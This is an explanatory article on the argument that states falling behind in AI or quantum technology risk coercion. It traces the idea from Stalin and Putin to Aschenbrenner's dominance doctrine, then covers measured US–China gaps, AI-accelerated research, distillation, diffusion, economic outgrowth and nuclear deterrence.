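# Falling behind in AI or quantum technology and the risk of being coerced

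## The argument that a state which falls behind will have to submit

Officials and writers in several countries argue that a state that falls too far behind its rivals in technology will lose the power to refuse their demands. Soviet leaders made this argument about heavy industry. People now make it mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and, less often, about quantum technology, meaning computers, sensors and communication links that exploit the physics of single particles. They usually conclude that the state must race to develop the technology, either to stay ahead or to catch up.

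Those who make the argument seldom set it out step by step. It needs four premises:

1. A state can fall behind by a margin that lasts.
2. That margin gives the leader means of coercion.
3. Those means make the weaker state give in.
4. Racing is the weaker state's best protection.

Each step in this argument needs its own evidence. Whether a gap can last depends on how research, manufacturing and the theft of secrets work. Whether a government gives in depends on what it fears, what it values and whom it believes. One can also accept the early steps and reject the last. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage, but conclude that racing to build it would be self-defeating.

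### The basic terms

A technology gap is how far one state's usable capability trails another's. Analysts measure it either in months or in what each side can do, and the two measures can give different results. In a slow-moving field, a state two years behind may have nearly the same weapons as the leader, while in a fast-moving one a few months could matter a great deal. Only usable capability counts, because a model in a laboratory does not help an army that has not learned to work with it.

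Coercion means getting a state to act against its wishes by threatening harm or by withholding something it needs. It differs from taking what one wants by force. In the winter of 1990–91, a coalition led by the United States tried to coerce Iraq into leaving Kuwait by threatening war. Iraq stayed, and the coalition then drove its army out by force.

Compellence is the use of threats to make a state do something or stop doing it, as when a government tells its neighbour to close a laboratory or lose its power grid to a cyberattack. Deterrence is the use of threats to keep a state from acting in the first place, as when the government warns its neighbour not to open the laboratory at all. A state that worries about falling behind usually worries about both, since the leader may gain new ways to compel it while its own power to deter weakens.

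Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in every field that matters strategically. Katzke and Futerman treat superintelligence as the clearest case in which being first would matter, because a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, whoever built it first.

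A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could stop the leader from getting its way. Katzke and Futerman use a narrower, military version of the idea with two conditions. The new technology must increase military power very quickly or suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

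A leading state can coerce others without a decisive strategic advantage, and many states have extracted concessions with much less. The argument therefore has a strong form, in which the leader can dictate terms on everything, and a modest form, in which a lead gives it leverage on some matters. Many people who warn about falling behind switch from one form to the other without saying so.

### From Stalin to Putin

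In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, a speech to a conference of industrial managers on 4 February 1931, Stalin argued that the Soviet Union could not slow its industrialisation because "those who fall behind get beaten." He listed Russia's defeats by the Mongol khans, the Swedes, the Poles, the British, the French and the Japanese, and blamed them all on its backwardness. The victors beat Russia, he said, because it was profitable and they could do it "with impunity". He judged the country to be fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced states and said it had to catch up in ten years or "go under".

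Stalin's speech contains all four premises in some form, but it differs from what people now write about AI. He was thinking mainly of defeat in war and the plunder that follows, and much less of a government that gives in to a threat before any fighting starts. He also believed that a latecomer with enough will could make up a century in a decade, whereas writers on superintelligence worry about a gap that no latecomer could ever close. And technology was only part of his complaint, since he listed military, cultural, political, industrial and agricultural backwardness together.

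His line has a close Chinese counterpart, *luohou jiu yao aida* (落后就要挨打), "the backward will be beaten". The Center for Strategic Translation, an American group that translates and annotates Chinese political writing, describes it in *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation* as a saying taught to Chinese schoolchildren. The words go back to Stalin, but in China they recall the country's own defeats. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Chinese forces outnumbered the British ten to one, but the British Navy outmanoeuvred and outgunned them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. More defeats followed, and the Center's *Century of National Humiliation* lists what China lost between 1842 and 1949, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and Manchuria, legal authority over foreigners in China, and control of its markets and currency.

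China's leader, Xi Jinping, told much the same story in a speech on Chinese modernization. He said that a policy of isolation made China miss the Industrial Revolution, and that after the Opium War the country sank by stages into a "semi-colonial, semi-feudal society". According to the Center for Strategic Translation, Chinese leaders also draw the lesson from history that the two dominant powers of the last three centuries were the leading innovators of their day. These leaders now hope for breakthroughs in AI and quantum computing, among other technologies. Some Chinese scholars interpret the nineteenth century differently. The historian Zhu Weizheng, for example, blamed the backwardness of the Qing dynasty's politics.

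Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, applied the idea to AI on 1 September 2017, in a televised lesson for the first day of the school year. He told students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", as the Associated Press reported in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017). He predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side which lost its drones would have "no other choice but to surrender". But he also said it was undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Meyer (2017) noted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin also spoke of threats that are hard to predict.

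His prepared opening that day did not mention AI, but it comes closer to the argument about submission. In the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he told the students that other countries had more people and better technology than Russia, and that Russia had to make "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty.

### The argument applied to AI

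Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the fullest modern versions of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He was writing for American readers, whose country was ahead and might lose its lead. He argued that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then mass-produce what they invented. As an example of what such a lead is worth, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimated that the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, but the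 ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI began improving itself very fast. He acknowledged that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

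Most of this concerns who would win a war. Aschenbrenner connects winning to the loser's submission when he explains what the winner should do with its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his proposal that, once an American victory was certain, the United States should offer China and its other adversaries a deal. They would accept a regime to stop the spread of the technology, and in return they would get a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs. He expected them to agree because "their only option is to come to the table". This is the situation a trailing state fears, though Aschenbrenner describes it from the perspective of the side he expects to win. He also argued for racing, because he found a safety treaty with China "fanciful": either party could break out of it too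 easily and would gain too much by doing so.

Amadori and colleagues found the same argument in a number of other writers and named it the "dominance doctrine", which they describe without endorsing. In the first step, AI systems take over AI research. The leader's systems then improve fastest, so even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader uses that lead to build weapons and defences that its rivals cannot match, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and shields against nuclear missiles. Finally, it shuts down every other AI programme, either by threat or by attack. One writer they cite, Dan Hendrycks, compared a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The argument also assumes that the people who build a superintelligence would be able to control it, though its proponents do not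 always say so. Those who doubt this assumption expect that nobody would win a race.

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, which the advisory firm American Global Strategies published after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, warns that countries that fall behind in AI will find themselves "dependent on foreign technology and vulnerable to coercion." If a country runs its offices, hospitals and army on another country's chips and models, the supplier can set conditions. The firm also wants a different kind of race, with lighter regulation, more electricity and, above all, customers abroad, so that other governments build on American systems before they build on Chinese ones. It even thinks that attempts to slow China down are likely to backfire.

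### Four outcomes that people run together

Stalin warned of enslavement, Putin warned of surrender, and American Global Strategies warned of dependence. These are different outcomes, and an argument showing that one is likely may still leave the others far-fetched.

The mildest form of submission is a single concession, in which a state does one thing against its wishes but goes on deciding for itself. In 1915 Japan pressed the Twenty-One Demands on China, and President Yuan Shikai gave way, but his government continued to govern. Chinese anger at the concession produced the phrase "century of humiliation", according to Wikipedia's *Century of humiliation*.

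Dependence is reliance on a foreign supplier that the state cannot replace quickly or cheaply. It gives the supplier something to withhold, but it need not involve a threat and may suit both sides for decades. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a report by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives an example. China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some computer chips, and processes 90 percent of all rare earths. During a trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of critical minerals and then relaxed the restrictions. The United States was dependent on China both before and after the dispute, but it never took orders from Beijing.

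Lasting submission goes much further. Here it means that a state accepts another state's orders on vital matters indefinitely. China under the nineteenth-century treaties is a fair example, although it answered to several powers at once. It kept its emperor, officials and army, but it could not try foreigners under its own law, had lost sovereign control of its markets, and owed heavy indemnities to the states that had defeated it. China made these concessions one after another, not in a single document, until together they amounted to something like subjection. This is one reason people who fear submission take small concessions so seriously.

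Formal surrender is a legal act. On 2 September 1945, for example, Japan's representatives signed a document that placed their emperor and government under the authority of the Allied commander. Surrender is the most dramatic of the four outcomes but not necessarily the most lasting. The occupation of Japan ended in 1952, while the treaty system in China lasted about a century. A state could also submit to a leader in AI without signing anything.

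### Why the weaker state's position matters

The strong form of the argument applies to a state with nuclear weapons only if the leader in AI can first take away that state's second-strike capability, its ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Until then, the leader could not credibly threaten to conquer it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of China and the United States. The United States might well win an all-out war, but it will not risk losing even one major city to find out. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make it possible to remove a second-strike capability by finding hidden submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Lonergan and Jensen, by contrast, think the nuclear deterrent of the United States keeps it secure even if China pulls ahead in AI. The modest form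 of the argument applies even to a state that keeps its second-strike capability, because nuclear weapons are of little use against a supplier who stops deliveries, as the dispute over minerals suggests.

A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector is exposed much sooner. Iraq was such a state in 1991, and it lost to guided bombs, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust, none of which Aschenbrenner considers "godlike or unfathomable". A leading state would not need superintelligence to repeat that. Most of these exposed states also could not realistically race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect that only rich states which control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could attempt it. For the rest, the advice to race makes sense only if it means something more modest, such as quickly adopting AI built elsewhere.

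The leader is unlikely to attack its own allies and may well be the reason that nobody else does. The risk for them is that it will refuse them its best models, its chips or its protection. An allied government that builds on American systems to be safe from China becomes more dependent on the United States with every contract. That makes its choice more awkward than it may look from Washington, or in Aschenbrenner's account, which counts the democracies as one camp that wins or loses together under American leadership. Some allies do have something to withhold in return. CSIS notes that firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have expertise in making advanced chips that the United States cannot easily move to its own territory.

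## How far a state can fall behind and whether it can catch up

The argument assumes that a state can fall behind by a lasting margin. For AI, China is the natural test because it is the only state close to the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

How far China trails depends on the measure. The model figures in the table below come from Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, as given in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The figures on use come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* and the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*.

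| What is compared | United States | China | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, by time | ahead | 7 months behind on average | Epoch AI's index of many tests | 2023 to about the end of 2025 |
| Best models, by score | 65 | 47 | Artificial Analysis index, from Huxiu | 8 December 2026 |
| Computing power | about 75% | 15% | share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, from Segal | May 2025 |
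| Use by the public | about 28% | about 16% | share of working-age people using generative AI, which Microsoft estimates from its own usage data | second half of 2025 |
| Use in factories | about 34,000 | about 295,000 | industrial robots installed in one year | 2024 |
| Military use | no reliable public figure | no reliable public figure | | |

### The best models

Analysts measure the gap in months by asking how long ago an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. By that method, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 but has ranged from four to fourteen. Some of this variation comes from release timing, because laboratories publish models every few weeks or months and the gap jumps whenever either side releases one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests fitting a smooth line to each country's models and comparing the lines.

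Some figures published in 2026 show China closing the AI gap with the US, while others show the gap widening. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put China's shortfall at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yet by December no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whereas in January the gap between the two countries' best models had been 4 points.

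Part of that jump comes from a new version of the test. It gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must do alone, and Chinese models are weaker at research and software engineering. But the gap also seems to have really widened, because Huxiu reports that in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18.

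Percentages can also mislead because the gap depends on how hard the test is. Two models might score 90 and 87 on an easy test, a gap of about 3 percent, but 60 and 40 on a hard one. A shrinking percentage can therefore mean that the follower is catching up or only that the test has become too easy for both. Estimates in months are steadier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. Four to nine months is probably a fair range for the end of 2026, and the higher figures are more recent.

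All of this concerns models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The gap between what American and Chinese researchers can use may therefore be larger, although China has unpublished models too. Carlos Perez, a security specialist whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, thinks the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

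### Computing power and use

The American lead is much larger in computing power, or compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI models. This lead also changes more slowly, because chip factories take years to build. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) gives an even wider gap than Segal does, with American firms controlling about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent. The gap between individual companies can be wider still. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

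American export controls keep many of the best chips out of China, though imperfectly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department cleared about ten companies, but months later The Cipher Brief reported that Nvidia had delivered nothing, because Beijing was steering its firms towards Chinese chips. China's government has evidently decided to accept a shortage now in order to build its own chip industry.

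Neither the United States nor China leads on every measure of use. Microsoft estimates that Americans are well ahead of the Chinese in using generative AI, although its data probably miss some use of Chinese products. The United States still ranked only 24th in the world, far behind Singapore at 61 percent. China leads in factories, where it installed more than eight times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. Kahl and Mitre add in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that China is pioneering "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers.

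Military use is the hardest to compare because the relevant information is secret. In their March 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI. The Cipher Brief describes fast-moving Chinese drone programmes and a government that can put civilian AI firms to work for the army. But its concrete example of the army using a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek, comes from military health care rather than combat. The American armed forces have their own trouble turning prototypes into systems that soldiers trust.

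### Why a lead might grow

People who expect even a lead of a few months to last usually rely on the first step of the dominance doctrine, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

Until recently this was mostly conjecture. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*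 (2026) gives the details.

This estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors, but METR also offers more mundane explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

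Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This makes the estimate harder to check. It also shows that a leading company believes its competitors could move faster with this information.

An example shows how such a speed-up would affect a gap. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, with capability measured in months of progress at the original speed. At month 0, the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the leader's speed of progress. The follower continues at the original speed until month 6, when it reaches the level the leader had at month 0 and doubles its speed too.

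| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap in capability | Gap on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 months |

The follower is always six months behind the leader, but the gap in capability has doubled because twice as much progress now happens in six months. If the speed doubled again on the same pattern, the capability gap would reach 24 while the time lag stayed at six months. A government that hears only that its rival is "six months ahead" could miss that the gap in capability is growing.

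The calendar gap also grows if the follower gains less from the loop. Suppose the follower's speed rises by only 50% at month 6. By month 18 it has reached 24, a level the leader passed at month 9, so the follower is nine months behind and the gap is still growing.

A shortage of compute could have that effect. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally in the search for better methods. If only one of them is multiplied, the search speeds up by just the square root of that multiple. By the same rule, a follower with equally good researchers and a fifth of the leader's compute would improve its methods at about 45 percent of the leader's pace.

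Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, used the model to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Training compute was growing anyway, so to double overall progress the company had to improve its methods roughly two to three times as fast as before. That takes four to nine times as much research labour. She raised the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated it at about twelve. She argues that if models keep improving, they will help more, and a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year.

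An earlier sign of such help came in July, when METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and assumed that the new code was as good as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

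The projection could fail if some part of research does not speed up. METR tested for this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models continued to improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to work on, the loop may slow down however fast the models write code. However, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

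The loop could be worse for states outside the two leading countries. Segal expects that the middle powers will never catch up if models continue to need enormous amounts of energy, chips and money and also begin to improve themselves rapidly.

### Copying, stealing and downloading

China has had a fraction of America's compute for years, yet its models have stayed within months of the American ones. Good engineering and the large number of competing Chinese firms explain some of this. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A follower can also take what the leader has already worked out.

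One method is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a great many questions and tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company gets some of the results of the leader's expensive training while paying only for the answers. Distillation is common, and companies also use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI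 models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could widen the gap by policing access to its models, but if distillation is only one factor, a crackdown would hinder China without stopping it. The gap widened in the autumn while American companies were restricting distillation, but they were also releasing new models quickly and the chip shortage was continuing, so the timing is weak evidence for either view.

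A company can only distill a model that it can query. If the leader keeps its best systems for its own research, the follower can learn only from the models the leader sells. The follower still needs chips to train on those models' answers.

A state that has fallen behind can steal technology that the leader will not sell. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, using a design copied from plans that Klaus Fuchs and others had passed to it. In AI, a thief might take a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make it work, or just learn which research ideas succeeded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing the company's secrets about AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

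AI secrets can often be told in a few sentences, which can save a rival months of failed experiments, and sometimes the leader publishes them. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used on each answer. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson says that graph alone made similar models much easier to build. However, automation might make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems did nearly all the research, few people would know the important facts, so a foreign intelligence service would have few people to recruit.

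Finally, a follower can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's permission. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones; its earlier estimate was three months. Open-weight models matter most to states that could never train such a model themselves. If these states have enough chips to run one, they can get most of the capability that the best closed models had a few months earlier. The model is free, and the supplier cannot take back a copy that is already on their machines. But they can get newer models this way only if someone keeps publishing them.

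These routes help a follower stay close to the leader, but they help much less with overtaking, since a follower can't copy what the leader hasn't yet done. Staying close may well be enough for a state that aims to avoid coercion.

### Being first and making use of it

Even a lasting lead in AI models might matter less than it seems. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that historians and governments pay too much attention to where an invention is made. In his account, the states that rose in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology, such as machine tools or electricity, most widely across their industries. This took decades and depended on training many ordinary engineers.

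His best-known case is the late nineteenth century. Germany had the strongest chemical industry and many of the best scientists, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained mechanical engineers widely and used machines in everything from sewing to farming. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips would make it the dominant economy. Japan did not overtake the United States, where computers came into wider use.

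If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead in the best model matters little, since firms and ministries need far longer than that to reorganise their work around it. Ding's theory does not necessarily favour China, either, because he found in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) that China ranked much lower at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Kahl and Mitre worry more about the United States, which they think could reach the frontier first but still fall behind in using AI in its factories and armed forces.

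Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that can rewrite a company's software, train its staff and run its machines might spread much faster than the electric motor did. If AI also does more and more of its own improvement, which electric motors could not do, the most advanced systems could improve faster than anyone can adopt earlier ones.

Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* that the competition is splitting into separate contests over models, chips, standards, and the use of AI in machines and armies, and that a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms selling the most advanced services and Chinese firms spreading slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world. He wrote in January 2026 that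 the difference between the two countries' best models was already marginal for many everyday purposes.

His forecast relied on Chinese models being cheap, but by December some were not. Huxiu reported that on Artificial Analysis's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. His broader point about factories and machines does not depend on those prices. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry quoted by the Lowy Institute, makes a similar argument. He rejects the idea of a race with a clear end point and thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

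The delay between inventing a military technology and using it can cancel a lead. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If the leader needs four years to turn a new model into a working weapon system, and the follower gets an equally good model seven months later but needs only three years, the follower's system is ready five months before the leader's. A battlefield system needs clean data, secure hardware, clear authority and people who trust it, and it must keep working after the enemy cuts its internet connection. OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, so engineers cannot build them into weapons.

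Some uses need none of this. Segal notes that American forces were already using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran in early 2026. An intelligence analyst can switch to a better model in an afternoon, and so can a hacker, since cyberattacks need no new factory. A short lead could therefore matter in planning, intelligence and hacking well before it mattered for drones or missiles. Whether it could ever matter for nuclear forces is a separate question.

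### Whether one economy could outgrow all the others

A state might also turn a lead in AI into so large a share of the world's output that the others no longer count for much. The basic arithmetic is short. Suppose a state produces 25 percent of world output, about the American share today, and grows by 20 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. Set world output at 100. After ten years:

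- the leader produces 25 × 1.20¹⁰ ≈ 155;
- the rest of the world produces 75 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 101;
- the leader's share is 155 ÷ (155 + 101) ≈ 61 percent.

The leader passes half of world output after a little more than seven years and reaches 90 percent after about twenty-two. The other countries' combined output still grows by a third in ten years, but their share of the world total shrinks.

The result depends heavily on how soon the others begin to copy the leader. If the rest of the world grows at 10 percent a year instead of 3, the leader's share after ten years is only 44 percent. If the rest grows at 3 percent for five years and then matches the leader's 20 percent, the leader's share rises to about 42 percent and stays there. Either shift would be historic, but the leader would still produce less than everyone else together.

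Davidson considers a more extreme case, in which growth keeps accelerating. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, an economy can manufacture more workers, which it cannot do today. More output then buys more labour, which produces more output. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and output follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. A bigger economy therefore grows faster than a smaller one, and its share of their combined output increases even if it has no other advantage.

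For example, two blocs that do not trade with or learn from each other might produce 60 and 40 percent of world output. If the larger bloc starts out growing 6 percent a year, the smaller one starts at 4 percent. The larger bloc's share of world output would then rise to 69 percent after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen, and 93 percent after sixteen. Shortly afterwards the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only a phase that ends when growth meets some physical limit.

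One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that countries that trade grow together. A United States with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow a trading bloc that had the other 75 percent and the same technology. It would first need to pass half of world output, and Davidson thinks it plausibly could. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he thinks a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

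No country is self-sufficient. For example, the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and without it the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering before it could make more of these machines. Davidson agrees that breaking off trade would be expensive, but thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss if its output then at least doubled every year.

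He takes the spread of technology most seriously. An American company with a superintelligent AI would still need factories, materials and workers, and most of these are abroad. So it might sell its AI's services to German manufacturers, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions to build advanced robots in German factories. Germany would then have the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many of its companies' most profitable sales, and the foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

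Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI state could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would be the most likely to do this, as a bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states. He also describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a state that used its lead to take control of energy and materials in space could keep its advantage even after others caught up technologically.

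Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and critics point to several bottlenecks. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that anything essential but hard to improve can hold back growth, however productive everything else becomes. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks and AI does 80 percent of the work for free. If everyone then moves to the remaining 20 percent, output can rise at most fivefold. Growing 20 percent a year for ten years would multiply output by 6.2, so AI would have to take over about 84 percent of all work within the decade. Davidson answers that AI and robots will eventually do all of it, so the dispute is largely about how soon.

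Physical production is another bottleneck, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build even with excellent instructions. Davidson himself has estimated that after AGI the stock of machines and buildings would take about a year to double at first. That is extremely fast by historical standards, but it leaves other states time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think laws, safety requirements and organisations' habits will slow change much more, and that the economic effects of AI will take decades to arrive. No large economy has sustained growth of 20 percent a year. China grew about 10 percent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology other countries had already developed.

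## Whether a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear power

Even an overwhelming economic lead does not let a state give orders to a rival with nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, but they have had little success in coercing it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made this comparison on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

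In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, even while its own army is losing. He compares conventional war to wrestling, which strength and skill decide, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer and weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

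A nuclear deterrent protects a state only on vital matters, such as its survival and core territory, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a lesser matter such as a tariff.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military superiority that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance and could do as it liked with its rivals. Fearon replies to the idea of subnuclear dominance that new ways of hurting a population only add to what nuclear weapons can already do, and that the victim can still respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. His argument is convincing where the victim's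 survival is at stake but less so on smaller matters, because a government whose power grid a rival could destroy might well give up a disputed reef. To make a nuclear power submit permanently, though, the leading state would have to take away its second-strike capability.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence would probably be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues say more cautiously that some of the weapons AI makes possible might do so. Fearon and Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, doubt that anyone could disarm a nuclear state that has taken sensible precautions.

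### How good a first strike would have to be

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of its weapons at about the same time, and even a small failure rate can leave several intact. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three weapons survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/300), or about 99.965 percent, per weapon.

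| Weapons | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
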